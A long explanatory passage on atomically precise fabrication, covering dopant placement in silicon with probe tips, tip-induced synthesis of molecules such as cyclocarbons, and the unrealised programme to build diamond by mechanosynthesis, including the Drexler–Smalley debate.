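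Wyrick and colleagues removed most of the randomness by shrinking the patch to one silicon pair. Only one molecule fits, and in all 26 patches it settled the same way, with the phosphorus and two hydrogens on one silicon atom and the third hydrogen on the other. Only one of 14 such molecules entered the crystal when left alone, so the researchers used the tip to clear two hydrogens from the neighbouring pair and then strip the hydrogens from the phosphorus. After two minutes of heating, all 12 of the phosphorus atoms they had treated this way were in the crystal.

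All 12 attempts succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 75%, so it does not establish the 100% yield the researchers report. The physical reasoning is stronger evidence than the count, because a patch that holds only one molecule cannot yield two phosphorus atoms. The phosphorus atom's final position can still be off by one lattice site.

The method is also slow. The researchers worked at 77 kelvin and identified each molecule by comparing its image with a catalogue of 754 simulated arrangements. In the roadmap, the same group reports that building a device with one such atom beside a small island of phosphorus took more than two weeks of an operator's time. Joris Keizer and Michelle Simmons, of the company Silicon Quantum Computing, consider the procedure practical only for a few sites.

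Changing the chemical helped more than extra work with the tip. In *Single-Atom Control of Arsenic Incorporation in Silicon for High-Yield Artificial Lattice Fabrication*, Stock, Warschkow and colleagues (2023) replaced phosphine with arsine, a similar gas that contains arsenic instead of phosphorus. Arsine breaks up faster on silicon and is less likely to re-form and escape when heated. Single arsenic atoms entered the crystal 97% (±2%) of the time, with no further manipulation by the tip. At that rate, an attempt to fill ten sites would fill all of them about three times in four. However, each atom can end up at any of four lattice sites, so its exact position is uncertain. Stock and colleagues used the method to make a flawless square of four arsenic atoms, but when the roadmap appeared nobody had yet built a working device from single arsenic atoms.

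### Which elements the method can place

Phosphorus and arsenic are still the main examples of dopants placed with atomic precision. At the end of 2025, Barrera and colleagues noted that researchers had achieved such placement with only a few elements and molecules. Boron works for patterned layers and thin wires, but not yet for single atoms. Work on bismuth is at an early stage. Erbium interests researchers because it emits light, but they do not yet have a suitable gas for it.

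The gas must remain a vapour in a very clean vacuum and stick only where the mask is open. Each molecule must carry just one atom of the wanted element and lose its other atoms without contaminating the crystal. Phosphine and arsine, which contain only hydrogen besides the dopant, meet these conditions well. Many other elements do not form a stable gas with hydrogen alone, so chemists are trying compounds with chlorine or bromine instead.

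In his chapter of the roadmap, Robert Butera of the Laboratory for Physical Sciences in Maryland writes that funding also keeps the list short. Funders usually want a working quantum device within a limited time, so groups repeat the phosphorus process instead of developing new chemistry. The range is therefore still narrow after thirty years partly because the chemistry is difficult and partly because the field is small and has one main customer.

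### Using many tips, or light

A single tip removes atoms one at a time, so the obvious way to go faster is to use many tips. Ordinary STM scanners are too big to pack closely. Scanners built as microelectromechanical systems (MEMS), which are tiny moving parts etched from silicon, would be much smaller and respond faster. Owen and his co-authors report that single MEMS-driven tips have matched ordinary ones in atomic-resolution imaging, and that one took an image at 2 micrometres per second, ten times their usual speed.

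That speed is for imaging with one tip. When the roadmap was written, arrays existed only as plans, so no one had measured how fast many tips could pattern at once. The next steps were to run two tips together and then build a module of perhaps four or nine. Designs exist for up to ten million scanners on a single wafer, but each tip would need its own control circuit, a supply of around 100 volts, and software to check its work. Lyding expects even an array of that size to be orders of magnitude too slow for making ordinary chips.

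Tips also wear out and change shape, and no two are alike. *Scanning Probe Lithography*, a 2022 review, describes neural networks that recognise surface defects before patterning starts, along with programs that reshape the tip. Such software has helped make dangling-bond patterns with little human intervention. In the roadmap, Wyrick and his co-authors say the software still has to be extended to handling molecules, the stage that took up so much of their operators' time.

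*EUV-induced hydrogen desorption as a step towards large-scale silicon quantum device patterning* shows that extreme ultraviolet light can remove hydrogen from silicon without a tip. The light works on a large area at once, but its expected resolution is about 8 nanometres, the width of some twenty atoms. It also needs so much energy that exposing one chip would take several minutes, even with more powerful sources than today's. The researchers propose using light for the wires and large features, and a tip only where single atoms matter.

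### The return on thirty years of work

The most widely used result of this research was accidental. While studying how electrons knock hydrogen off silicon, researchers found that deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, is far harder to remove. Several large chipmakers now treat their transistors with deuterium to make them last longer, a process that doesn't involve placing individual atoms.

The main use of dopant placement is in quantum computing. Silicon Quantum Computing was founded in 2017 to build processors from phosphorus atoms. Its researchers and their university colleagues in Sydney made a single-atom transistor in 2012, an integrated circuit in 2022 and a register of four quantum bits in 2024. Keizer and Simmons believe that current methods can make the control and sensing parts for about 1,000 quantum bits, and that larger processors will need automation and perhaps many tips.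 Hydrogen lithography also prepares surfaces for other experiments. Cowie and colleagues used electron pulses to clear hydrogen from the sites for their carbon pairs, although molecular tools can also remove it at zero voltage.

Error-free patterns have grown slowly. In the roadmap, Robert Wolkow, one of Achal's co-authors, reports perfect groups of more than 100 dangling bonds, up from 62 in 2018. He expects a more accurate scanner to allow patterns of many thousands soon. But he estimates that fabrication must become 100,000 times faster before complex devices are practical, and the improvements demonstrated so far amount to a factor of about 1,000. His forecast may be optimistic, because the 2018 paper lists Quantum Silicon, a company in the same business, among its authors' affiliations.

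John Randall of Zyvex Labs has the largest ambitions for the technique. He argues that it is already digital, like computing, because each bond is either intact or broken, the crystal lattice gives every atom an address, and mistakes can be found by imaging and then repaired. He proposes moving on to mechanosynthesis, first with large instruments and then with ever smaller ones working in parallel, and joining tiny perfect parts into bigger ones. He calls the throughput problem daunting.

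Randall's comparison fits the hydrogen mask well, since Achal and colleagues could find a wrong bond and reset it, but it fits the dopants less well. If a phosphorus atom fails to enter the crystal, researchers can restore the mask and start again at that site, though this takes many hours. Electron beams can already move single dopants inside a crystal, but Schofield and colleagues write that no technology yet exists for correcting misplaced ones, so a dopant buried in the wrong place stays there for now. The dopants are also only a tiny part of the device. The silicon around them arrives as vapour and crystallises without the tip positioning it.

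## Making and reshaping single molecules with a probe tip

Hydrogen lithography repeats a single reaction, the removal of hydrogen from silicon. Probe tips have driven a much wider range of reactions in small organic molecules on cold metal or salt. *Skeletal editing by tip-induced chemistry* (Mishra, Malave and colleagues, 2025) lists eight kinds of bond that tips have broken, including carbon's bonds to chlorine, bromine, iodine, oxygen and hydrogen. Tips have also joined molecules, opened and closed rings, and removed single atoms from inside a ring. Almost all of these experiments used a voltage to supply the energy, so they do not count as mechanosynthesis.

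### Joining two carbon rings on copper

In 1904 Fritz Ullmann and colleagues found that heating iodobenzene with copper powder produces biphenyl. Iodobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with an iodine atom attached, and biphenyl is two of these carbon rings bonded together, without the iodine. The heat detaches the iodine, lets the rings move around until they meet, and joins them. In *Inducing All Steps of a Chemical Reaction with the Scanning Tunneling Microscope* (2000), Hla, Bartels and colleagues carried out each of these steps with an STM tip at 20 kelvin, which is far too cold for the reaction to happen by itself.

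The researchers chose molecules lodged against a step in the copper surface, held the tip above one of them and applied 1.5 volts for several seconds. Electrons from the tip broke the bond between carbon and iodine but left the rest of the molecule intact, because its other bonds are two to three times as strong. A sudden change in the current showed when the bond had broken. They did this to 175 molecules and found that the rate of bond breaking rose in proportion to the current, which means a single electron can break the bond.

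Next, they moved an iodine atom out of the way and dragged one ring along the step until its centre was 0.39 nanometres from the centre of another. The rings did not bond, and they separated whenever the researchers tried to move them as a pair. Each ring was probably still attached to a copper atom. Applying 0.5 volts for ten seconds joined them, and the distance between their centres grew to 0.44 nanometres, close to the 0.43 expected for biphenyl. To test the bond, the researchers pulled one end of the molecule with the tip, and the rest followed. They reported no overall yield, so the experiment does not show how often the full sequence works.

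The tip's position determined which rings met, but which bond broke depended on how strong each bond was. Chemists have since applied this by designing starting molecules, called precursors, with weak bonds wherever they want a reaction.

### Rings of pure carbon

Cyclo[18]carbon is a ring made only of 18 carbon atoms. Chemists had never isolated it because it is so reactive, and theorists disagreed about whether its bonds were all the same length. Kaiser, Scriven and colleagues (2019), in *An sp-hybridized molecular carbon allotrope, cyclo[18]carbon*, made it with a probe tip and found that long and short bonds alternate.

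Their precursor was the same ring with six carbon monoxide groups attached, which masked its most reactive parts. They evaporated it onto copper partly covered with two layers of table salt, because reactive molecules survive on salt. At 5 kelvin, they held the tip a few nanometres to one side of a molecule and raised the voltage to about 3 volts for a few seconds. The carbon monoxide groups usually came off in pairs. Removing the first pair took at least 1.5 volts, and the last pair about 2.5.

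The yield was 13% from 90 attempts. When the researchers treated an intact precursor, the ring broke open 26% of the time, and 21% of the time it became a different ring that did not react further. In the final step, with one pair of groups left, 13% of attempts produced the finished ring and 38% broke it.

The voltage worked even from several nanometres away, probably because energetic electrons travelled along the boundary between the salt and the copper. The tip therefore supplied energy to a small area, and the precursor's design largely determined what happened there.

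Later work achieved much higher yields. *Synthesis of Cyclo[18]carbon via Debromination of C18Br6* reports a 64% yield from a precursor with bromine atoms instead of carbon monoxide groups. In *On-surface synthesis and aromaticity of large cyclocarbons*, Sellies, Vitek and colleagues (2026) made a ring of 22 carbon atoms 172 times, with a yield of about 73%. They went back to carbon monoxide groups but used pulses of a tenth of a second from directly above the molecule.

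### Selecting a product by voltage

A pulse usually breaks the weakest bond and leads to one particular product, as Leo Gross of IBM explains in the interview *A Conversation with Leo Gross*. Gross and his colleagues came across an exception by accident. Albrecht, Fatayer and colleagues (2022), in *Selectivity in single-molecule reactions by tip-induced redox chemistry*, removed four chlorine atoms from a molecule on salt at 5 kelvin. The remaining 26 atoms settled into one of three main arrangements, which differ in the middle of the molecule:

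- a single ring of ten atoms, the result in 62% of cases
- a ring of four atoms fused to a ring of eight
- two fused rings of six.

Further pulses between +0.9 and +1.7 volts turned the four-and-eight form into the ten-atom ring, which did not change back at these voltages. Pulses between −0.9 and −1.7 volts switched the molecule back and forth between those two forms. At about −1.9 volts, the ten-atom ring usually turned into the two six-atom rings.

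The mechanism involves adding or removing electrons. At the positive voltages, an electron briefly enters an orbital of the four-and-eight form, weakening the central bond, which then breaks. The tip's electric field probably contributes little, because it points towards the surface while the atoms move parallel to the surface.

This is the clearest case of an operator selecting among products, but it works only within a narrow range. At +2.5 volts, about half of the rearrangements produced the two six-atom rings and a quarter produced each of the other forms. Even in the range where the molecule switches both ways, the operator has to check the result and may have to pulse again, which is possible because the molecule loses no atoms. The operator can likewise try again when an atom slides into the wrong hollow.

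### Building larger structures from molecules

In 2021 Zhong and colleagues extended the Ullmann method to a salt surface, where the fragments do not bond to a metal. They used current from the tip to remove bromine atoms from flat molecules, move the molecules and join them. Images in *Constructing Covalent Organic Nanoarchitectures Molecule by Molecule via Scanning Probe Manipulation*, by the microscope's maker, Scienta Omicron, show chains of two and then three units of pyrene (a molecule of four fused rings). Another chain of three had a defect because its carbon skeleton had rearranged to form two five-sided rings. According to *Technologies for investigating single-molecule chemical reactions*, the group also joined different kinds of molecule and controlled which sites bonded.

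Sellies and colleagues also joined their carbon rings into larger ones. They moved two rings of 22 atoms together with voltage pulses, then applied a pulse between them. This usually left two rings that shared a bond, and another pulse broke that bond to make a single ring of 44 atoms. By adding more rings, they made rings of 66 and then 88 atoms. The previous record was 50.

The largest ring took at least nine chemical steps: unmasking four small rings, fusing rings three times and opening shared bonds twice. The researchers can replace a small ring that breaks during unmasking, but a bad fusion can ruin everything joined so far. The group made 19 rings of 44 atoms, seven of 66 and only two of 88. These counts leave out failed attempts, so they are not yields.

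### Other new molecules from 2025 and 2026

Rončević, Paschke and colleagues (2025), in *A molecule with half-Möbius topology*, made a ring of 13 carbon atoms with an unusual electronic structure. A Möbius strip makes a half turn on its way round, so a path along it takes two circuits to return to its start. This molecule's orbitals make only a quarter turn, so a path along them takes four. The researchers could switch the molecule between a left-handed twist, a right-handed twist and no twist. They made it by using pulses to remove eight of a precursor's ten chlorine atoms. The pulses also produced flat versions with the last two chlorine atoms in other places, so the researchers did not fully control which atoms came off.

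Mishra and colleagues edited the skeleton of a molecule instead of removing groups from its edge. The molecule had an oxygen atom in a seven-atom ring. They applied 99 pulses to 28 molecules, and 21 of these reacted, giving six products. In three cases, the oxygen left and the ring closed up to form perylene, a flat molecule of carbon and hydrogen. In ten others, the ring closed up but the oxygen stayed attached at the edge. The seven molecules that didn't react either moved or disappeared.

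A 2026 follow-up, *Selectivity in Tip-Induced Skeletal Editing via Heteroatom Substitution*, used sulfur in place of oxygen. Of the 17 molecules that reacted, 16 lost their sulfur atom. As before, the improvement came from changing the precursor, which made the outcome much more predictable, though only about a third of the 47 pulses succeeded. Mishra and colleagues describe inserting an atom into a ring, or swapping one atom for another, as a challenge for future work.

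*Tuning aromaticity of cyclocarbons by heteroatom doping* reports that chemists have also made rings of 12 carbon atoms and one sulfur or nitrogen atom. *When Organic Chemistry Meets Surface Science* (Peña, Pozo and Pérez, 2026) cites another example of software control, in which AI guided and carried out the reaction steps that make triangulenes (triangular pieces of graphene).

### Comparing the reactions

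The yields below measure different things and allow only a rough comparison. A voltage drove the bond changes in every row except the last.

| Reaction | Surface | Temperature | Driving force | Yield | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining two carbon rings (Hla and colleagues) | Copper | 20 K | Current | – | Two bonds broken, one formed |
| Unmasking cyclo[18]carbon (Kaiser and colleagues) | Salt on copper | 5 K | Probably current | 13% | Three pairs of groups removed |
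| Joining flat molecules (Zhong and colleagues) | Salt on copper | 5.2 K | Current | – | Three units joined |
| Rearranging a molecule (Albrecht and colleagues) | Salt on copper | 5 K | Current | 62% for the most common first product | Four chlorine atoms removed, then repeated switching |
| Editing a ring that contains oxygen (Mishra and colleagues) | Salt on copper | 5 K | Voltage pulse | 21% of pulses caused a reaction | One edit |
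| Fusing carbon rings (Sellies and colleagues) | Salt on gold | 5 K | Probably current | 73% for each starting ring | At least nine steps |
| Adding carbon pairs (Cowie and colleagues) | Silicon with hydrogen | 4 K | Mechanical contact | 84% to 97% per transfer | Nine transfers for separate pairs, four for a structure with chains |

An electric field can also influence a reaction. Albrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a field changed the yield of a Diels–Alder reaction, which joins two molecules by forming a ring.

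### Why most products lie flat

Cowie and colleagues point out that the covalent structures made with tips extend mostly along the surface, although their method can also build carbon chains on silicon from above. Even the half-Möbius molecule is nearly flat, with the bonds to its chlorine atoms calculated to tilt only about 12 degrees out of the plane.

Flat molecules are also easier to check. An AFM senses the atoms nearest its tip, so it can show every bond in a flat molecule but not atoms that sit below the others. Most of the molecules that Mishra and colleagues started with had their oxygen atom pointing down, where the microscope could not detect it.

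The choice of surface is also a trade-off. Salt doesn't react with reactive molecules, but it barely holds them. In the sulfur experiments, molecules on open salt always vanished after a pulse, so the researchers worked on molecules lodged against the edge of an extra salt layer. Metals and silicon hold molecules better but interfere with the chemistry. When Mishra and colleagues tried to edit molecules on bare copper, the fragments bonded to the metal or unintended bonds broke. On silicon, Adamkiewicz, Bohamud and colleagues (2021), in *Tip-Induced β-Hydrogen Dissociation in an Alkyl Group Bound on Si(001)*, used a tip to split a hydrogen atom from a small carbon group, and the hydrogen and the carbon each formed a new bond to the surface.

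Building a solid layer by layer requires a base that holds the structure firmly and bonds only where the operator wants. Salt doesn't form such bonds, so experience with molecules on salt is little help in working out how to add a second layer.

### How much of the work ordinary chemistry does

Peña and colleagues write that Richard Feynman's 1959 vision of building molecules atom by atom "has become a reality". Feynman imagined a physicist putting each atom in its place to make any substance a chemist wrote down. These experiments fall well short of that, because chemists had already assembled most of each molecule in a flask.

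All 18 atoms of the cyclo[18]carbon ring were already joined when the precursor reached the microscope, and the tip only removed the masks. Making that precursor took six laboratory steps. One had a yield of 7%, and the six yields multiply to about 4%. *On-surface synthesis of a doubly anti-aromatic carbon allotrope* describes similar work for a ring of 16 carbon atoms. One step had a yield of 20%, and another worked only after the chemists had tested many conditions.

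The ring of 88 atoms depended only slightly more on the tip. In the mechanism that Sellies and colleagues calculated, each fusion forms two bonds between carbon atoms, so three fusions account for at most six of the 88 bonds in the finished ring.

Precursors also have to survive the heating that evaporates them onto the surface, which becomes harder as they get bigger. Some of Kaiser and colleagues' molecules had already broken apart when they landed. Sellies and colleagues fused small rings partly to avoid this problem.

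Heat often works better than a tip for forming many bonds. It acts on all the molecules on a surface at once, and Peña and colleagues describe a precursor that formed 12 new carbon–carbon bonds when researchers heated it on gold. But heat gives no control over individual molecules, and chemists still have to build the shape of the product into the precursor.

A tip can therefore finish, join and rearrange molecules that chemists have prepared for the purpose, but a new product usually requires a new precursor. Building a block of diamond from small carbon fragments would be a different kind of task, because the probe would have to form nearly all the bonds itself.

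## The attempt to build diamond with a probe

K. Eric Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*, based on his doctoral thesis, works out molecular manufacturing in detail and proposes machinery made of diamond and similarly stiff, strongly bonded solids. People in this debate call such solids diamondoid, though chemists use the word for a family of small, cage-shaped hydrocarbons. Strength was one attraction of these materials. A more practical one, Drexler wrote in Nanowerk's *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, is that stiff structures are easier to model than proteins, partly because small errors in the calculated forces hardly affect the results.

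Diamond is much harder to work with in the laboratory. Researchers spent years calculating how a probe might build it, and the one experimental team that joined them could not get a clear image of a diamond surface.

### Drexler's calculated speeds and error rates

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler calculated how fast and how precisely the arms in his factories could work. By his figures, as summarised by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that investigated the subject, each arm would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres and carry out more than a million operations per second. A factory full of them would build a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

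That is 10,000 times faster than the precise mode of hydrogen lithography, but the distances are tiny. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes Drexler's arm as 100 nanometres long, with 49 parts and about four million atoms. If its tip travelled 100 nanometres out and back for each operation, it would move at only 0.2 metres per second.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so assembling it in three hours would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ arms if each operation adds one atom. Together the arms would weigh only about a gram, but nobody could make that many one at a time, so the scheme needs arms that build more arms.

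Drexler made the arm stiff because heat makes its tip wander. If *k*ₛ is the stiffness with which the arm holds the tip, the chance of finding the tip a distance *x* from its target falls roughly as

exp(−*k*ₛ*x*² / 2*k*T),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. Suppose the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre and *x* is 0.15 nanometres, about the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. At room temperature the expression comes to about 10⁻¹². Doubling the stiffness brings it down to about 10⁻²⁴. This steep dependence helps explain how Drexler could arrive at an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ for an arm that has to bring a fragment to one end of a carbon–carbon double bond and not the other.

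A simpler machine would not need to be as reliable. Freitas and Merkle describe Drexler's minimal version, with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, which could tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations. At one operation per atom, it would copy itself without error about 82% of the time.

The formula above counts only misses. A fragment that arrives in the right place may still form the wrong bond, or stay attached to the arm. The chemist Richard Smalley thought such failures would make the whole idea unworkable.

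### Smalley's objections and Drexler's reply

Smalley had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. He published his objections in *Scientific American* in 2001, and Drexler answered with an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces that letter and the three that followed.

Smalley pictured an assembler as a hand that picks up atoms. His "fat fingers" objection was that a reaction involves many atoms at once, and there is no room for enough fingers to control them all. His "sticky fingers" objection was that atoms would bond to the fingers and not come off.

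Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a whole reactive molecule, whose bonds would keep its atoms in place. The arm would only have to control the position and angle at which the molecule meets the workpiece. Keeping molecules apart until they are needed would prevent most side reactions. Two molecules held together in the right orientation would collide more than a trillion times a second until they reacted. For suitably chosen molecules, Drexler argued, each step would be as reliable as a switching operation in a computer.

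Smalley took Drexler to agree that fingers could not place single atoms, and welcomed this. He then addressed Drexler's comparison of assemblers with enzymes. Enzymes control reactions precisely, he wrote, but they work only in water, and living things cannot make crystals of silicon, steel or copper. He argued that a machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that chemical groups fixed beside the reacting ones could do the work of a solvent or catalyst.

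In his last letter, Smalley granted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He also feared that talk of self-copying machines would lose nanotechnology its public support. Drexler thought that declaring such machines impossible would leave the United States unprepared for real dangers.

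Smalley doubted that anyone could do "enzymelike chemistry of arbitrary complexity with only dry surfaces and a vacuum". Much simpler reactions were already possible under those conditions. Seven months before the letters appeared, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues had reported using a probe to remove single silicon atoms from a crystal and put others in, by force alone. Their result didn't show whether complex chemistry was possible. Smalley also predicted that the list of reactions that work would be short. It is still short, even after Cowie and colleagues added to it in 2026 by placing carbon pairs on silicon, but only experiments can show how many reactions work.

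The sticky fingers problem also remains, in a different form. A tool has to bond to its cargo strongly enough to carry it, but weakly enough for the workpiece to pull it away. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle spent much of the following decade calculating whether a tool could do that on diamond.

### The tools that Freitas and Merkle designed

Freitas and Merkle began their programme in 2000 at Zyvex, the Texas company that also worked on hydrogen lithography. They wanted to build a desktop factory that would turn simple hydrocarbons, such as natural gas, into diamond products. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, the programme had grown by 2010 into a loose network of 25 people at 13 institutions.

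A probe would build the diamond in repeated cycles. Hydrogen normally caps a diamond surface, as it does the silicon in hydrogen lithography. One tool would remove chosen hydrogen atoms (abstraction), leaving dangling bonds. Another would place a pair of carbon atoms on the exposed sites. A third would add hydrogen wherever the new surface needed capping (donation).

Merkle and Freitas published the carbon-pair tool in 2003. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Annotated Bibliography on Diamond Mechanosynthesis* describes it as the first complete tool proposed for placing carbon on diamond at a chosen position. Its body consists of small carbon cages joined together. In the main version, germanium atoms replace two of the corner carbon atoms. The cargo of two carbons is attached to the germanium atoms, which should release it more easily than carbon atoms would.

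Freitas also proposed a way to make the tool, described in Zyvex Labs' patent *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*. Chemists would produce the tool molecules in bulk and attach them upside down to a surface. They would then grow a diamond crystal around a molecule, using an ordinary process that deposits carbon from a gas. The crystal would serve as a handle, and breaking it off the surface would free the tool.

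In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a minimal set of nine tools. Three carry out abstraction, donation and the placing of carbon pairs, and the other six support those three. The set uses only carbon, germanium and hydrogen, taken from four simple gases. Freitas and Merkle worked out 65 reaction sequences with 328 steps in all. They calculated energies for every step with density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing the energies of atoms and bonds, and found 354 distinct side reactions that could spoil the sequences. They expected the reactions to be highly reliable at 80 kelvin and moderately reliable at room temperature.

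In theory, the nine tools provide a complete set of reactions for building diamond, recharging one another and making new copies of themselves. They are not a self-replicating machine, because something else has to move them and keep the vacuum clean. At first, that would be a microscope with a person operating it.

The computational physicist who writes as titotal (2023) lists the programme's four stages in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*: demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, assemble complex structures under program control, run many assembly lines in parallel, and build a nanofactory. Freitas and Merkle expected to finish the first three by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. The projection assumed much more money than they had. The Collaboration put the ideal funding at $1 million to $5 million a year, but until 2007 participants contributed time and equipment worth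 about $200,000 a year.

### Whether the tool would leave its carbon behind

In 2004 David Mann, Freitas, Merkle and a colleague calculated what should happen when the carbon-pair tool touches bare diamond and pulls away, and titotal goes through their results. The carbon pair bonds to the diamond on contact, releasing about 3 eV. Pulling the tool off and leaving the carbon behind then takes about 5 eV. The microscope can easily supply that, but tearing the carbon back off the diamond takes less energy. When the team simulated the atoms' motion, the germanium tool failed to leave its carbon behind in four runs out of five. A version with silicon in place of germanium failed every time.

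Two years later, *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (Peng, Freitas and colleagues, 2006) reported a much better result, obtained by simulating the withdrawal in small steps. The germanium tool now left its carbon on the diamond at up to 300 kelvin, about room temperature. The silicon tool worked at 80 kelvin but not at 300, and a tin version became distorted.

titotal finds it odd that the germanium tool should reliably end up in the state with the higher energy. That is possible, because the pull adds energy and the bond that breaks first depends on how the strain is shared. Still, the two studies reached opposite conclusions about the same tool, and there was no experiment to decide between them.

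In 2005, Drexler and Damian Allis proposed a tool designed to avoid this problem. It forms a stable ring when it loses its carbon pair, so giving up the carbon lowers the total energy by more than 1.6 eV on average. They calculated that a transfer at room temperature would fail about once in 10²⁴ operations. That figure is based on the energy difference, so it leaves out failures such as contamination of the tool.

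Loaded tools can also ruin one another. Mann and colleagues found that two tools tend to fuse if their carbon atoms meet. If the carbon on one tool touches the side of another, it tears off hydrogen atoms and can no longer bond to the diamond. This hardly matters for a single tool on a microscope, but a factory would have to keep a vast number of loaded tools apart. Tools floating freely would soon spoil, but Drexler's machinery would keep them apart by holding each one on a fixed path.

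Even a successful transfer can leave a defect. Another 2004 study by the same group found that a second carbon pair placed close to the first can settle in any of 19 arrangements, five of which are stable enough to count as permanent defects. Three pairs have 35 possible arrangements, including ten such defects.

Peng and colleagues calculated that the tool could miss its target by 0.05 to 0.1 nanometres without causing these defects when placing an isolated pair. When placing a pair between two others, it could miss by only 0.03 nanometres in the tightest direction. Eigler's microscope had already kept uncontrolled motion to a fifteenth of that. A good instrument could therefore position the tool accurately enough, if the operator could see the diamond's atoms and knew what was on the end of the tip.

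### Silicon atoms moved by force alone

While this work went on, Japanese researchers were already doing mechanosynthesis on other materials. Oyabu and colleagues used an AFM with a silicon tip on a silicon crystal, at low temperature and with no applied voltage. They pressed the tip gently onto a chosen atom until the atom came loose, without disturbing those around it. They could also leave an atom at an empty site by pressing the tip there. The Nanofactory Collaboration counts their 2003 paper as the first demonstration of mechanosynthesis in a vacuum. Oyabu's group repeated the process with germanium a year later.

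In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto, Oyabu's colleague Oscar Custance and others made whole patterns this way at room temperature. They swapped tin and silicon atoms as Alonso Perez and colleagues describe, using only the pressure of the tip. They also exchanged lead and indium atoms. In 2014 Shigeki Kawai and colleagues drew a Swiss cross on the surface of table salt by replacing chlorine with bromine, also at room temperature.

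These patterns don't need the extreme cold that xenon does, because each new atom sits inside the surface layer, where its neighbours hold it. An AFM can also check the result. In 2007 Sugimoto and colleagues distinguished silicon, tin and lead atoms by measuring the force each exerted on the tip.

An exchange puts one atom in and takes one out, so the pattern never gets thicker. Oyabu and colleagues could add an atom, but only to fill a gap in the existing surface. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, said that nobody had yet built a three-dimensional object one atom at a time while controlling the path of every atom.

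### Ten months of work on diamond at Nottingham

Philip Moriarty came to the programme as a critic. In a 2004 debate, he called the carbon-pair reaction "practically near-impossible". Some steps require an operator to find one tool with another, and he asked how this would be done. His own group pushed fullerene molecules around on silicon, and he had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes his complaint that nobody had taken even the most basic step, removing a hydrogen atom from diamond mechanically. Another group had removed single hydrogen atoms from diamond with an STM in 2003, but using current instead of force.

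Moriarty nevertheless thought the idea worth testing, and his correspondence with Freitas led to a joint project. A British research council gave it the equivalent of about $3 million over five years, starting in October 2008. According to the Foresight Institute's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface (video)*, the official announcement listed the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Freitas and Merkle worked, among the partners.

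The team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred AFM images. Moriarty explained why to titotal. The usual repairs to a bad tip work well on silicon because they give the tip a fresh silicon end, but diamond is too hard for this. The team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back to the diamond, which was frustratingly slow.

A good diamond surface also takes much more work to prepare than a silicon one. Heating a silicon crystal and letting it cool routinely produces large areas that are flat to the atom. According to the Foresight Institute, Moriarty told one of its audiences in 2013 that diamond surfaces are hard both to create and to image.

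Without clear images, the team could not have aimed a carbon pair or checked whether it had stayed in place. Researchers had already seen diamond's atoms with STMs, so titotal's conclusion that only one group has ever imaged the diamond surface in question is true only of the AFM. Moriarty's team needed the AFM because they wanted to drive reactions by force and had to measure that force.

After about a year, they switched to silicon and did much better. Atoms on the silicon surface they used sit in tilted pairs, with one atom higher than the other. The researchers could make a chosen pair tilt the other way by pressing with the tip. This was a mechanical change, but it neither added nor removed atoms.

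The Nottingham project never tested the carbon-pair tool, so its failure is not evidence that the reaction doesn't work. The calculations had assumed a clean diamond surface and a perfect tool, but the team spent all its time on diamond just producing a surface it could image. titotal's view that the calculations are useless for building a nanofactory until imaging improves is probably too harsh, because the tool that Blue and colleagues used on silicon in 2026 also carries a pair of carbon atoms on germanium.

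### Whether anyone has placed carbon on diamond since

Apparently nobody has placed carbon on diamond with a probe. Freitas and Merkle's bibliography, last updated in July 2017, had "No entries" in its section for experiments with diamond-building tools. The Nanofactory Collaboration's main page, revised in December 2026, still lists the first controlled demonstration on diamond as its initial practical goal, although much of the text dates from about 2010. The main recent addition is another plan, published in 2025, for getting from experiments to a working nanofactory. The programme has therefore not completed its first stage, although the first three were due by 2023.

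It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the difficulty of working with diamond and how much from lack of effort. The value of the work rose to only about $800,000 a year after 2008, mostly because of the Nottingham grant, and only one experimental team worked on the central problem, for less than a year. A larger programme might have found a better way to prepare the tips and surfaces.

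Moriarty concluded that silicon was the better material to start with. He told GiveWell in 2014 that atom-by-atom manufacturing was probably possible in principle for a fairly narrow range of materials. He thought that, optimistically, probes might build small three-dimensional objects in about 30 years, and that anything like a factory would take longer. In 2023, titotal guessed that a nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research. The groups that have since placed carbon with molecular tools have all built on silicon.

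## Removing atoms and placing carbon with designed molecular tools

So far, all the experiments that place carbon on silicon with molecular tools come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. It continues the programme that Freitas and Merkle began, and both co-wrote its three main papers. Damian Allis, who designed a diamond-building tool with Drexler in 2005, gives some of the history in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* on his website, Somewhereville. In 2008 he joined Nanofactory Corporation alongside two leading proponents of diamondoid nanotechnology. The Canadian Bank Note Company, a security printer, bought the firm in 2017 and now pays for the research together with the Canadian government.

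The researchers gave up diamond as the building surface but still built with carbon. They also reversed the usual arrangement of the microscope.

### A flat probe and upright molecules

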